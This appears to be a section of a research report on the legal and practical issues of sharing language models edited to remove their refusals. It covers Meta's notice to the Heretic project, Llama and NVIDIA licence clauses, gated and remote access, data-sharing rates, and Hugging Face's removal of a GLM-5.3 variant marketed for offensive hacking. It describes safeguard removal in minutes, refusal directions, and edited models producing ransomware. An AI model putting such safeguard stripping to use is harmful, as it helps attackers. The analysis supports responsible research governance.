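Young had most of the information needed for a basic check of this kind. For each original model, Young could have compared the new versions with the best edited version already public, using the same requests and ability tests, and restricted access to any new version that was clearly more useful for harm. The new versions of Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3.1 would probably have passed. For the small Qwen models, Mistral-Small-2409 and Gemma 2, Young would first have had to test the edited versions that other people had published.

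## Meta's legal notice over edited Llama models

Young withheld the edited Gemma 2 models as a precaution. Six months earlier, the project behind Heretic had taken its edited Llama models offline because Meta objected to them.

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the Heretic project's own statement, which Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* summarise. In May 2026 a services company acting for Meta emailed the project a legal notice about its Llama derivatives. The project complied at once and removed all of them from the repositories it controlled.

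Neither outlet names the models, says how many there were, reproduces the notice or identifies a licence clause as Meta's basis for it. No other public account seems to identify a clause either. Meta may not have relied on one, since it could instead have claimed copyright in the weights or objected to the use of its trademark.

In a sarcastic reply, the project announced that it was "recanting" the Llama models and remarked that the Llama family ranked among the 200 best available, behind only 168 models from 23 competitors. It also pointed out that Meta faces lawsuits and investigations over how it created Llama.

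### What stayed online

The project kept its program online and put a second copy of the code on Codeberg, a hosting site based in Germany. It said it was also working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. The removal covered only Llama derivatives, and in November Young could still download and test the edited Qwen3.8-27B from heretic-org.

Anyone with Heretic could remake the missing models. The Financial Times reported on 25 May that it had used the program to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times also published the report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The project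 had no control over most of those models.

Meta declined to comment for that report, which does not mention the notice. Neither summary of the project's statement gives a date, so it is unclear whether the newspaper's tests prompted Meta to act.

GitHub, which hosts the main copy of Heretic, told the Financial Times that it does not ban source code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. It does ban material that directly supports unlawful attacks. Meta would therefore have had a harder time getting the program removed than the models, unless it could show that the code infringed its rights.

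### Notices to a host and notices to a publisher

Meta had sent notices over its models before. In March 2023, after the weights of the first LLaMA leaked, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove what it called "Meta Properties" and to take action against the account holder, stating under penalty of perjury that it was acting for the owner of an exclusive right. Meta also complained to Hugging Face about a page there. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, relayed the complaint publicly in *Legal issue(s)*, saying that Meta had described the page as copyright infringement or "improper/unauthorized use".

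Those complaints went to the hosts. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, a host can avoid liability for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. The user can then dispute the removal by sending a counter-notice. ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* explains that on Hugging Face, the site may restore the files if the claimant doesn't start legal action within 14 US business days of the counter-notice.

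The 2026 notice went to the project itself, so this procedure did not apply. The project could comply, dispute the notice or wait for a lawsuit. Such a notice may also never become public, because the host need not receive a copy. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives. By November 2025 its list had 15 entries, the latest from July 2024, and the only one from Meta was the LLaMA complaint of March 2023.

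### The terms of the Llama licence

Meta gives Llama users broad permission to copy, modify and distribute the models free of charge. Under the Llama 4 agreement, anyone who distributes Llama or a derivative work must include a copy of the agreement and a notice file, and display "Built with Llama". If they used Llama to make another AI model, that model's name must also begin with "Llama". An edited model called "Uncensored-Llama" would breach the naming rule even if nobody objected to the edit.

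These conditions are easy to meet. The acceptable-use policy, which is part of the agreement, is the larger obstacle because it forbids removing safety measures. Meta added that ban with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, and the policies for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 do not contain it. Someone who used an edited Llama 3.1 for a forbidden purpose, such as writing malware, could still breach the older policy, but Meta would find it much harder to object to the edit alone.

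Even the newer wording is open to argument. Under the policy, users promise not to "use, or allow others to use" Llama for a list of forbidden acts. A researcher could argue that they used Heretic to remove the safety measures and only modified Llama. On this reading, the clause covers asking Llama to help break another system's safeguards, but not editing Llama itself.

This reading is strained because the same clause forbids enabling "functionality disabled by Meta", and Meta can disable functions only in its own products. The clause also appears under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights, so a researcher could argue, as with the Gemma policy, that the heading limits the clause. Neither argument is strong enough to make publishing an edited Llama 4 legally safe.

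The table compares how the Llama 4 terms apply to three things a researcher might share.

| Term | Edited weights | Refusal direction | General editing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the agreement and notice file, and display "Built with Llama" | Applies | Applies if a direction is a derivative work | Does not apply |
| Begin the model's name with "Llama" | Applies | Does not apply, because a direction is not a model | Does not apply |
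| Do not remove safety measures | Making the model probably breaches it | Testing the direction on Llama probably breaches it | Writing the code does not breach it, but running it on Llama might |
| Do not facilitate their removal | Publication may breach it | Publication may breach it | Publication may breach it, but the case is weaker |

The legal case against sharing code is weaker than the case against sharing edited models, because a general tool works on many companies' models. A programmer who has never used Llama also has not accepted Meta's licence agreement. The Heretic project could not make that second argument because it had published edited Llama models, and Meta treats using or distributing any part of Llama as acceptance of the agreement.

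Publishing a refusal direction carries more legal risk than publishing general code because a direction works on only one model. The main use of a Llama 4 direction is to suppress that model's refusals, so it would be difficult to argue that publishing it does not facilitate this. A researcher who publishes the direction as evidence about how refusal works has a better argument, but the clause makes no exception for research.

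### Termination and the duty to delete

Meta may end the agreement if a user breaches any of its terms. The user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Meta does not promise the user time to correct the breach first.

It is less obvious what the user has to delete. The Llama 3.1 licence (Meta, 2024) defines the model to include its trained weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning it, and the "Llama Materials" include any portion of these. It also gives users ownership of the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. A researcher may therefore own the edit, but would have to delete the edited model file because nearly all the weights in it are still Meta's.

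Refusal directions, refusal counts, judges' labels, checksums and search logs contain no portion of the weights. The plain wording would let a researcher keep all of these after deleting the models, and other people could still redo the statistics. Google's Gemma terms are stricter because users must also delete derivatives, which might include a refusal direction.

Deletion matters most for an edited model that nobody can rebuild exactly, because nobody could measure it again.

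### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Meta has to decide to end a user's rights, but under the 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License, users automatically lose all rights under the licence if they bypass, disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model without a "substantially similar" one appropriate to their use. NVIDIA's definition of a guardrail also covers technical limitations, encryption and authentication.

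| Question | Llama 4 terms | NVIDIA Open Model License, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clause require intent? | Yes, the user must act "intentionally" | No |
| Does weakening a safeguard count? | Unclear, since Meta refers to circumventing or removing it | Yes |
| Can the user substitute another safeguard? | Meta makes no such exception | Yes, if it is substantially similar |
| When do the user's rights end? | When Meta ends the agreement | Automatically |

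NVIDIA's wording fits trained refusals better than Google's phrase "safety filters", because it refers to guardrails contained in the model. It could also affect people who never meant to change those guardrails. Further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that trained an NVIDIA model on medical notes might lose its rights without noticing. The exception for substitute guardrails would protect the hospital if it added its own filter.

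The exception is of little use for a safety-removal experiment, because researchers have to see how the model behaves without safeguards. They could argue that a locked server with a few authorised users is an adequate substitute for the safeguards, but restricting who can use a model is not very similar to restricting what it will answer.

NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Llama, so anyone who edits one of those models has to consider Meta's licence as well as NVIDIA's.

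### Whether Meta could enforce its terms

If the project had refused to comply, Meta's chances in court would have depended largely on whether copyright protects the weights and whether the project had accepted the licence. Meta's possible claims would have differed considerably depending on the answers.

| | The user accepted the terms | The user never accepted them |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright protects the weights | Breach of contract, and possibly copyright infringement | Copyright infringement, because the user has no permission to copy |
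| Copyright does not protect the weights | Breach of contract only, if the court allows the claim | No obvious claim |

Someone who never agreed to the licence therefore has the strongest legal position if copyright does not protect the weights, but a weak one if it does.

Henderson and Lemley's first doubt about copyright concerns authorship. US copyright protects works by human authors, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. That case was about a picture that Stephen Thaler said an AI system had made on its own. People design a language model and choose its training data, but a training program sets the billions of numbers in the weights.

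Henderson and Lemley's position on the weights themselves seems stronger than the counterargument a developer could make, that copyright protects ordinary computer programs even though a machine produces the final file. A compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote into a form the computer can run, whereas a training program produces numbers that nobody wrote or chose. Meta would have a better claim to other files that people often copy along with the weights, such as code, settings and documentation, although some of these may be too short or too functional to qualify.

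Meta has also been the defendant in a dispute over the legal nature of its weights. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of writers claimed that the LLaMA models were derivative works of their books. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this argument nonsensical because the models are software code that creates abstract mathematical relationships and do not recast or adapt the text of the books.

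Both sides could use that description in a dispute over edited models. Meta could point out that copyright protects software code, and the person who edited the model could point out that it does not protect mathematical relationships. Chhabria did not have to choose between the two, because the writers' claim did not depend on whether Meta owned the weights.

European courts have also ruled on whether a model contains copies of its training material. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model. Both rulings concern other people's rights in the training material, so a developer that wants to stop someone sharing edited weights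 still has to show that it has rights of its own.

### Contracts and people who never clicked

Meta could avoid the copyright question by suing for breach of contract, but it would then have to prove that the person had agreed to the terms. This is easy if they clicked to accept the licence before downloading Llama from Meta, but harder if they got a copy from another site.

US courts are reluctant to bind people to terms they had no reason to notice. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to enforce terms linked at the bottom of the bookseller's web pages, because customers did not have to read or accept them. But a person who publishes an edited Llama model will often have seen the licence, since whoever shared the original had to include a copy. If that person includes the licence with the edited version, as Meta requires, they also provide evidence that they knew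 about it.

A court may still refuse to enforce a valid contract if doing so would create a private version of copyright. Federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law, including some contract claims, and Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions make this a serious problem for AI developers. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed claims based on X's terms against a company that copied public posts, partly because X was trying to control material in which it held no copyright.

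The best precedent for Meta is an older case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a different appeals court enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. The court reasoned that a contract restricts only the people who accept it, unlike copyright, which restricts everyone. Like the listings, model weights are expensive to produce, easy to copy and perhaps not protected by copyright.

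Henderson and Lemley expect clauses on responsible use to do better in court than clauses that forbid competition. A ban on removing safeguards is a responsible-use clause, which improves Meta's position. They would still prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, because private terms can discourage good-faith research as well as misuse. But developers have fewer ways to respond to misuse if courts will not enforce their terms.

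None of this helped the Heretic project in practice. A volunteer project that contests a notice may face years of legal costs, but it loses very little by removing some models, particularly when anyone can remake them. Meta achieved its immediate aim without a ruling, so the notice is evidence of what Meta is willing to demand, not of what a court would order.

Meta did not resolve the uncertainty either. It revised the licence page in August 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists only changes to web addresses since the 11 May version.

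### New models under Apache-2.0

Three months after the notice, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can edit and republish. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that it has a "clean Apache 2.0 license", which he considered an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Meta also promised to release the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026).

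Google had already made the same change with Gemma 4. Under Apache-2.0, neither company can end a user's rights for removing a model's refusals. They can still object to misleading uses of their trademarks, and the law still applies to what people do with the models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the history of Hugging Face downloads up to August 2025 and found that the wider trend was in the opposite direction, with licences allowing open use losing share to licences with use policies. This is compatible with the count by Chae and colleagues, because permissive licences can lose share and still be in the majority.

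The two prominent releases matter because Llama and Gemma were among the best-known models with use restrictions, and people who edit models tend to prefer recent ones. Two releases are still too few to establish that the trend has reversed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, had long objected to Meta calling Llama open source.

The change does nothing for people who work with Meta's older models, because Llama keeps its original terms.

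### A university group that holds edited Llama models

The Heretic notice concerned models that the project had published. Suppose instead that a university group has edited Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 for a study of refusals, and keeps the edited models on a server that only its members can use. The rules on names and notices hardly affect the group, because it has distributed nothing.

The acceptable-use policies apply to private work too. For Llama 3.2, making the edited model may already have been a breach. For Llama 3.1, the edit itself is probably allowed, but testing the model with requests for malware could be a breach, because Meta forbids using Llama to create it. Meta is unlikely to learn of private experiments or to object to careful ones, but the group would be relying on Meta not to enforce its policies.

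The group also needs to know who accepted the licence. The Llama 3.1 licence defines the licensee to include an employer if the person accepting has legal authority to bind it. A doctoral student who accepted the licence probably lacked that authority and may have accepted only for themselves. If a university office accepted the terms for everyone, a breach by one group could put other departments' Llama projects at risk.

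The Llama 4 policy also withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, as a comment under the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* points out. The Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. A university may not count as a company, but its researchers are individuals, so a group in Paris or Berlin may have no right to use Llama 4, whether or not it removes the refusals.

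If the group has published its edited models and receives a notice, it can reasonably ask which files and clause the notice concerns before permanently deleting anything. Making the repository private in the meantime would stop further downloads. If the notice went to Hugging Face instead, the group could file a counter-notice, but whoever signs it must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court and state under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. Few researchers would want to sign one without help from the university's lawyers.

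The group can store its labels, logs, checksums and code separately from the weights, so that deleting the models would not destroy the rest of the evidence. Sending the models to a reviewer or a colleague elsewhere would count as making them available, so the distribution rules would apply.

The group could avoid most of these problems in new experiments by using a model licensed under Apache-2.0. It may still need Llama to follow up earlier work, since the 2023 and 2024 teams both edited Llama models. In that case, it could ask Meta for written permission, or publish its code and results and let others obtain the original model themselves.

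## Access on request: from LLaMA in 2023 to gated repositories

A researcher can keep an edited model off the public internet and still give copies to people who apply. Meta tried this form of access with an unedited model, the first LLaMA. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), invited applications from academics, industry research laboratories and people in government or civil society. Meta promised to decide case by case, and licensed the model for noncommercial research to "prevent misuse".

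LLaMA is a reasonable comparison for a model edited to remove its safeguards because it rarely refused requests. In a 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as a son and asking a parent for money, a request ChatGPT refused.

### One week from the first applications to the leak

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). People download pieces of a torrent's files from each other's computers, so no single host could take the model down.

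CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that a Meta spokesperson acknowledged some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the company's approach still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

Meta also tried to limit the spread by sending GitHub a takedown notice on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. The notice named one repository, but Meta stated that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, according to a note it added to Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The notice did not affect copies already on people's own computers.

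Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the public but available to anyone malicious who looked for it. From then on, the approval process mainly restricted people who respected Meta's terms.

Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used against a leak. They also asked whether it had considered keeping the model on its own computers and letting researchers use it there. Anyone planning to share an edited model on request could benefit from answering the same questions first.

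In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free of charge and no longer only for research. By then it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, according to Meta. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take

100,000 × 10 minutes = 1,000,000 minutes ≈ 16,700 hours,

or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. An edited model from a university study would attract far fewer applications, so its authors could check each one more thoroughly than Meta could.

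### Why the number of recipients matters

CyberScoop does not identify the person who posted the link. The poster may have been an approved researcher, someone who got the files from one, or someone who had evaded the checks. In each case, one person's post let anyone get the files without approval.

The risk therefore grows with the number of copies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model and that recipients act independently. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With 1,000 recipients it is

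1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Better vetting makes each recipient less likely to leak the files, but it cannot rule out leaks by honest researchers, who may leave a laptop on a train, put files in a shared folder or give copies to colleagues who never applied.

A holder could try to deter leaks by making a different tiny change to each copy, so that the holder could trace a leaked file to its recipient. But each copy's checksum would then differ from that of the model in the paper, so recipients could no longer confirm for themselves that they had the same file. The holder would have to record a checksum for every copy and show that the changes did not affect the results. A recipient who suspected such a mark could also remove it by altering the file again.

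### Four forms of access

Whoever holds a model can control access to it in several ways, which differ in how much the holder learns about applicants and in whether applicants receive the weights.

| Form of access | What the holder checks | What the holder records | What the holder cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | That the person has logged in and accepted the terms | Username, email address and answers to any extra questions | A download by anyone with an account |
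| Manual approval | Whatever the holder chooses to find out about the applicant | The same details and the decision | An approved person passing the files on |
| Signed agreement | Who is signing and whether they can bind their institution | Named users, permitted uses and duties | A breach, although the holder knows whom to hold responsible |
| Remote use | The user's account and, if the holder wishes, each experiment | Every request and result | Misuse of the results that users receive |

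Hugging Face offers automatic and manual approval for models that its content policy allows. Approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The site gives access only to individuals, so each member of a research team has to apply. The author can add questions to the request form, but with automatic approval, applicants get the files immediately, whatever they answer.

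With manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each request and can withdraw access later. Withdrawing access stops future downloads but does not delete copies the person already has. According to Hugging Face, a rejected person cannot apply again, though they could presumably open another account. The author can also download a list of everyone who has access.

Manual decisions can also be inconsistent. In a forum thread called *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user who had obtained the model from Meta's site could not get it through Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's employees make the decisions and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. A holder who writes down the criteria beforehand can at least check whether similar applicants got the same answer.

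A signed agreement can give the holder a much better legal position, because it establishes who accepted which terms. It also takes time and can put applicants off. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (2025) describes asking one team for a model that the team's paper offered on request. The team replied helpfully but required a model-sharing agreement that limited use and required compliance with EU regulations. The researchers decided that this left too much uncertainty to count the model as available.

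### Gates on OLMo 2 and Apertus

Young put the five edited OLMo 2 models behind an automatic gate because no edited version seemed to be public already.

The developers of Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, use a gate for their ordinary models. They released version 1.5 in October 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain that the gate records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the developers send updates to people who deploy the models. The developers can do both without refusing anyone access.

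Both groups of models are licensed under Apache-2.0, which lets anyone given access repost the files on an ungated page. The original access records would not include people who downloaded the files there. Young's added use restrictions might still apply to the edited OLMo 2 models, but they do not require a gate.

The records are still useful. If Young found another fault like the missing line in the Gemma 2 settings file, Young could use the list of email addresses to warn everyone who had downloaded a faulty copy. The list could also help investigate a leak, but only by narrowing down the possible sources. An email address reveals little about someone who opened an account to misuse the model.

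An automatic gate therefore does little to justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous to publish without one. It is most useful when the author would be willing to publish the model anyway but wants to know who has it.

### Running experiments on someone else's machine

Researchers who study a model's internal activity usually need its weights, because an ordinary chat service returns only text. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project backed by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the models' internal calculations remotely, without having their own copy of the weights.

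*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes software for running experiments on remotely hosted models. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with a program called NNsight. The program turns the experiment into an "intervention graph", a description of which internal values to read or change, and sends the graph to NDIF. NDIF runs the experiment on a model it has already loaded and returns the results. Many people can use the same loaded model, and according to NDIF, some tasks take only a fraction of a second.

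The models include Llama-3.1-405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, which is more than most university groups can run. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that has a compatible design and processes requests in the order they arrive.

NDIF is meant to save researchers the cost of running large models, and the original weights of many models it offers are public. But someone holding an edited model could use the same design to let a second team measure refusal rates, try new prompts and examine internal activity, while keeping the weights private and recording every request.

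Researchers could test some claims without storing an edited model. For example, they could test a claim about a refusal direction by changing the activations of a hosted copy of the original model during a run. However, this would not reproduce faults in a particular edited file.

Remote use has its own weaknesses. *eDIF* describes NNsight as a tool for inspecting parameters as well as activity, so a holder who wanted to protect the weights would have to restrict what users can retrieve. Suppose the holder limited each user to 1 megabyte of returned numbers a day. Copying a 54-gigabyte model would then take

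54,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a day = 54,000 days, or about 148 years,

but 10 kilobytes, the size of a refusal direction, would fit into the first day's allowance a hundred times. A limit like this protects the full model much better than it protects a small file that describes the edit.

Users also have to trust the host. Because they never receive the model file, they can't compute a checksum to confirm that the model on the server is the one in the paper. Comparing its answers with published labels would probably expose a crude substitution but not a subtle one. The host can also see their experiments, which may discourage a rival team from testing an unpublished idea. If the holder stops paying for the computer, users can no longer check the results.

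### How often researchers honour requests

Access on request also depends on someone answering. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues offered to share their test requests with anyone who asked. Scientists in other fields have made thousands of similar offers.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether biomedical researchers who offer to share their data do so when asked. They examined every article published in January 2019 by 333 open-access BioMed Central journals. In 1,792 of the articles, the authors had indicated that they would share their data. Gabelica and colleagues wrote to all of them. Of those contacted, 254 replied and 122 (6.8%) provided the data.

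Other studies have found higher rates, but seldom more than half. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) followed up 84 publications from the German research organisation and obtained data for about 20%. Hussey's *Data is not available upon request* examined 52 psychology articles that used one particular test, and obtained data from 17% of those that offered it on request. Only 42% of the 52 had any statement about data, so the 17% is based on at most 22 articles.

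Most failed requests are never answered. For *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (2025), researchers asked 118 authors of medical reviews for data and code. Only five refused, but 83 never replied and eight had email addresses that no longer worked. The 22 who sent something took 37 days on average. In the Max Planck study, about half the authors did not reply, and about 8% could not be reached at their old address.

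The way people ask for data seems to affect whether they get it. For *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a team requested 35 datasets from education research and received 18. The team wrote to every author on each paper from an official university account, sent a reminder after 15 days and waited another 15 days. This persistence may have helped, and so may the fact that the papers were recent. In neuroimaging, *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) reports that 52% of requests got a reply and 29% produced something useful. Researchers were less likely to reply to someone they did not know, which is a problem for a system meant to help independent critics.

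These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, report that only 31% of authors in clinical research provided access. They emailed 419 authors, of whom 137 replied and 43 said they were able and willing to share. The 31% is the share of those who replied:

43 ÷ 137 ≈ 31%, but 43 ÷ 419 ≈ 10%.

They did not ask authors to send any data, so even the 10% measures willingness and not delivery.

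Holders of edited models could grant requests more often than holders of medical data, because they have no patients' privacy to protect and only have to send a few files. But those who fear misuse have a reason to refuse that psychology researchers don't have. No comparable study of requests for edited models seems to exist. The radiology study is the closest, since it covers trained AI models, but only one of the 113 deep-learning studies it examined offered a model on request.

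Someone who needs models from several teams may not get them all, even if teams grant requests at a fairly good rate. Suppose a person building a detector asks five teams for one edited model each, and each team has a 50% chance of sending it. The chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each team's chance is 20%, the chance of getting all five falls to about 1 in 3,000.

Requests may also become more important as open publication declines. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning research easier to verify, examined accepted papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and the share with public weights fell less sharply. Authors who promise to answer requests instead could be more reliable if they used a shared address that still works after staff leave, named a deputy and committed to a deadline.

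### When private sharing breaches the licence

A researcher who chooses recipients carefully still needs permission to send them someone else's model. If the licence forbids redistribution, sending one private copy can breach it just as a public download page can.

In its notice to GitHub about the first LLaMA, Meta stated that nobody could transmit the model without the company's express written permission. On that view, an approved researcher who edited LLaMA could not send the result even to another approved researcher. The first researcher could have sent an adapter for the second to combine with their own copy of LLaMA, but after the leak anyone who obtained the adapter could have used it.

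Later licences allow redistribution but attach conditions, which also apply to private copies. Google's Gemma terms count access through a hosted service as distribution, so hosting the edited Gemma 2 models would not resolve the doubt that led Young to withhold them. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the "Built with Llama" rule also covers products and services that incorporate the model, so it could apply to a research server open to outside users.

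The developer is less likely to find out about private sharing than about public sharing. Meta confirms that it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model unless they tell it or publish the results. But a holder who relies on this has an incentive to keep poor records, because a full log of who received the model would document every breach.

The holder of an edited model can sometimes let others test it without sending it to them. The learning analytics survey describes a system called MORF, which lets researchers analyse educational data without direct access to it. The holder could similarly run another team's test program and return the scores. The edited model would stay on the holder's computer, though the developer might not allow the test.

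A researcher who is unsure whether a licence allows an experiment is safer asking the developer than guessing. Meta invites researchers, universities and government bodies to email it a detailed request if the Llama terms forbid their intended use or leave it unclear, and considers each case individually. Its help page gives no deadline or criteria. Written permission would settle a question that the wording of the licence leaves open. A refusal would make it harder to claim later that the terms were unclear, which may be why some researchers would rather not ask.

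### A worked request

For example, a university group might keep edited versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 on a private server. A doctoral student at another university might email to ask for both because the student's team is building a detector that examines a model's weights for signs that someone has removed its refusals.

The group should first establish who is asking. A university email address is some evidence, but accounts can be stolen, and students sometimes keep them after leaving. The group can write to the student's supervisor at the address listed on the university's website, not one supplied in the email. It should also ask who else would use the models, because the student probably doesn't work alone.

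Next, the group needs to know what the team would do with the models and whether that requires the weights. A team that only wanted to check a refusal rate could use published labels or send its test program to the group. This team's detector reads weights, so it has a stronger case for getting a copy. But the group could still ask why the team can't use an edited model under Apache-2.0, since dozens are public and carry no comparable legal risk. A good answer would be that the team has already tried those and wants to know whether the detector works on the Llama family.

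Meta's ban on removing safety measures covers Llama 3.2 but not Llama 3.1. The group can therefore probably send its edited version of Llama 3.1 if it follows the rules on notices and names. Sending the edited Llama 3.2 might count as helping others to remove its safeguards, so the group should email Meta before it sends anything. The email should describe the edit, the recipient, the purpose and the security arrangements, and should cover the group's tests as well as the transfer. If Meta does not reply, the group still has no permission.

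The group sharing the models could ask the receiving team to keep them on one server with individual accounts, turn off automatic backups to outside services and delete them by a set date. The group should send the files over an encrypted connection, and the team should compare the checksums on arrival to confirm that it has the model from the paper. The group cannot check whether the team deleted every copy, so it should not send any model whose leak it would consider unacceptable.

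The agreement should also cover onward sharing, where ordinary research practice creates most of the difficulty. The student may move to another university, a co-author may want to repeat a test, or a journal reviewer may ask to see the model. The simplest rule is that only named people may use the files and everyone else must apply to the group. The team should be free to publish its detector and its scores, including results that embarrass the group. If the team trains the detector on the edited models, both sides should agree beforehand whether the team may publish the detector's weights.

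A colleague who did not work on the study should review each request for access. The person who made the edit understands it best but has a personal interest in the decision, since the requesting team might find a mistake in the original study. The university's legal office should approve any agreement that binds the university. The group could promise a decision within 30 days and keep a short written reason for each one, so that someone could later check whether it refused critics more often than friends.

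If the group sends only the edited Llama 3.1, the student can start work while Meta considers the request about Llama 3.2. If Meta refuses, the group could ask to run the detector on its own server and return only the scores.

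## Hugging Face and the rules on hosting edited models

A researcher who doesn't want to handle individual requests will usually post an edited model on Hugging Face. The site has its own upload rules and can remove a model even if the original developer's licence allows people to share it. Because most people look for open-weight models there, the company largely decides which edited models are easy to find and download.

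### What the content policy forbids

When Hugging Face updated its content policy in 2023, it called consent a core value and said that the risks of models need more in-depth analysis than those of static content (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). Consent is a useful test for fake images of real people, but it is less useful for a text model that has stopped refusing, since nobody's consent is obviously at stake.

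The clause most relevant to edited models covers computer security. It prohibits "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, which reproduces part of the policy.

Neither rule mentions refusals or safeguards. A model without refusals will help with a break-in, but it will also answer questions about tax or poetry, and the fact that it helps with a break-in does not mean that someone designed it for that. The policy therefore seems to allow models that only lack safeguards and to forbid those made for attacks.

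Both the changes made to a model and its publisher's description can indicate what it is designed for. Ablation affects refusals on every subject, while further training on working exploits makes a model better at hacking in particular. The description can conflict with the changes, because a publisher can advertise an ordinary ablated model as a hacking tool without changing its weights.

The rule on malicious code is harder to interpret. Hugging Face clearly does not apply it to every model that will write malware on request, which would require removing most capable edited models and some unedited ones, including GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic got past with simple techniques. A narrower reading would cover files that contain malware or exist mainly to produce it.

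Hugging Face also says it may moderate "other types of Content" as machine learning advances, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. The company can therefore remove a model even if the researcher has complied with every listed rule.

### The October removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reported the removal in the online publication Transformer on 11 November and found that similar models were still available.

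One of them was another edited GLM-5.3 from the same creator, who claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it. Other publishers openly advertised models for offensive hacking. One said its version of GLM-5.3 had produced ransomware and working keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. If the company judges models by their publishers' descriptions, that could explain why it left up the same creator's other version of GLM-5.3, which is advertised as abliterated and not as a hacking tool. It would not explain why models advertised for attacks also stayed up.

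Perhaps nobody had reported those models. Users can report a repository for an ethical or legal issue, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The site hosts more than 3 million models, so its staff cannot examine each one closely. They may never have looked at a model that is still online, so a researcher cannot safely treat it as a precedent.

Hugging Face does not appear to have changed its rules at the time. Its content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October 2026.

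The creator may know more than the public about the removal, because the European Union's Digital Services Act normally requires a host to give users its reasons for removing their content. The host does not have to give those reasons to journalists. A short public explanation would help other people who publish edited models tell whether the description, the model or something else caused the removal.

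### Woodward, Kurtz and Weidmann

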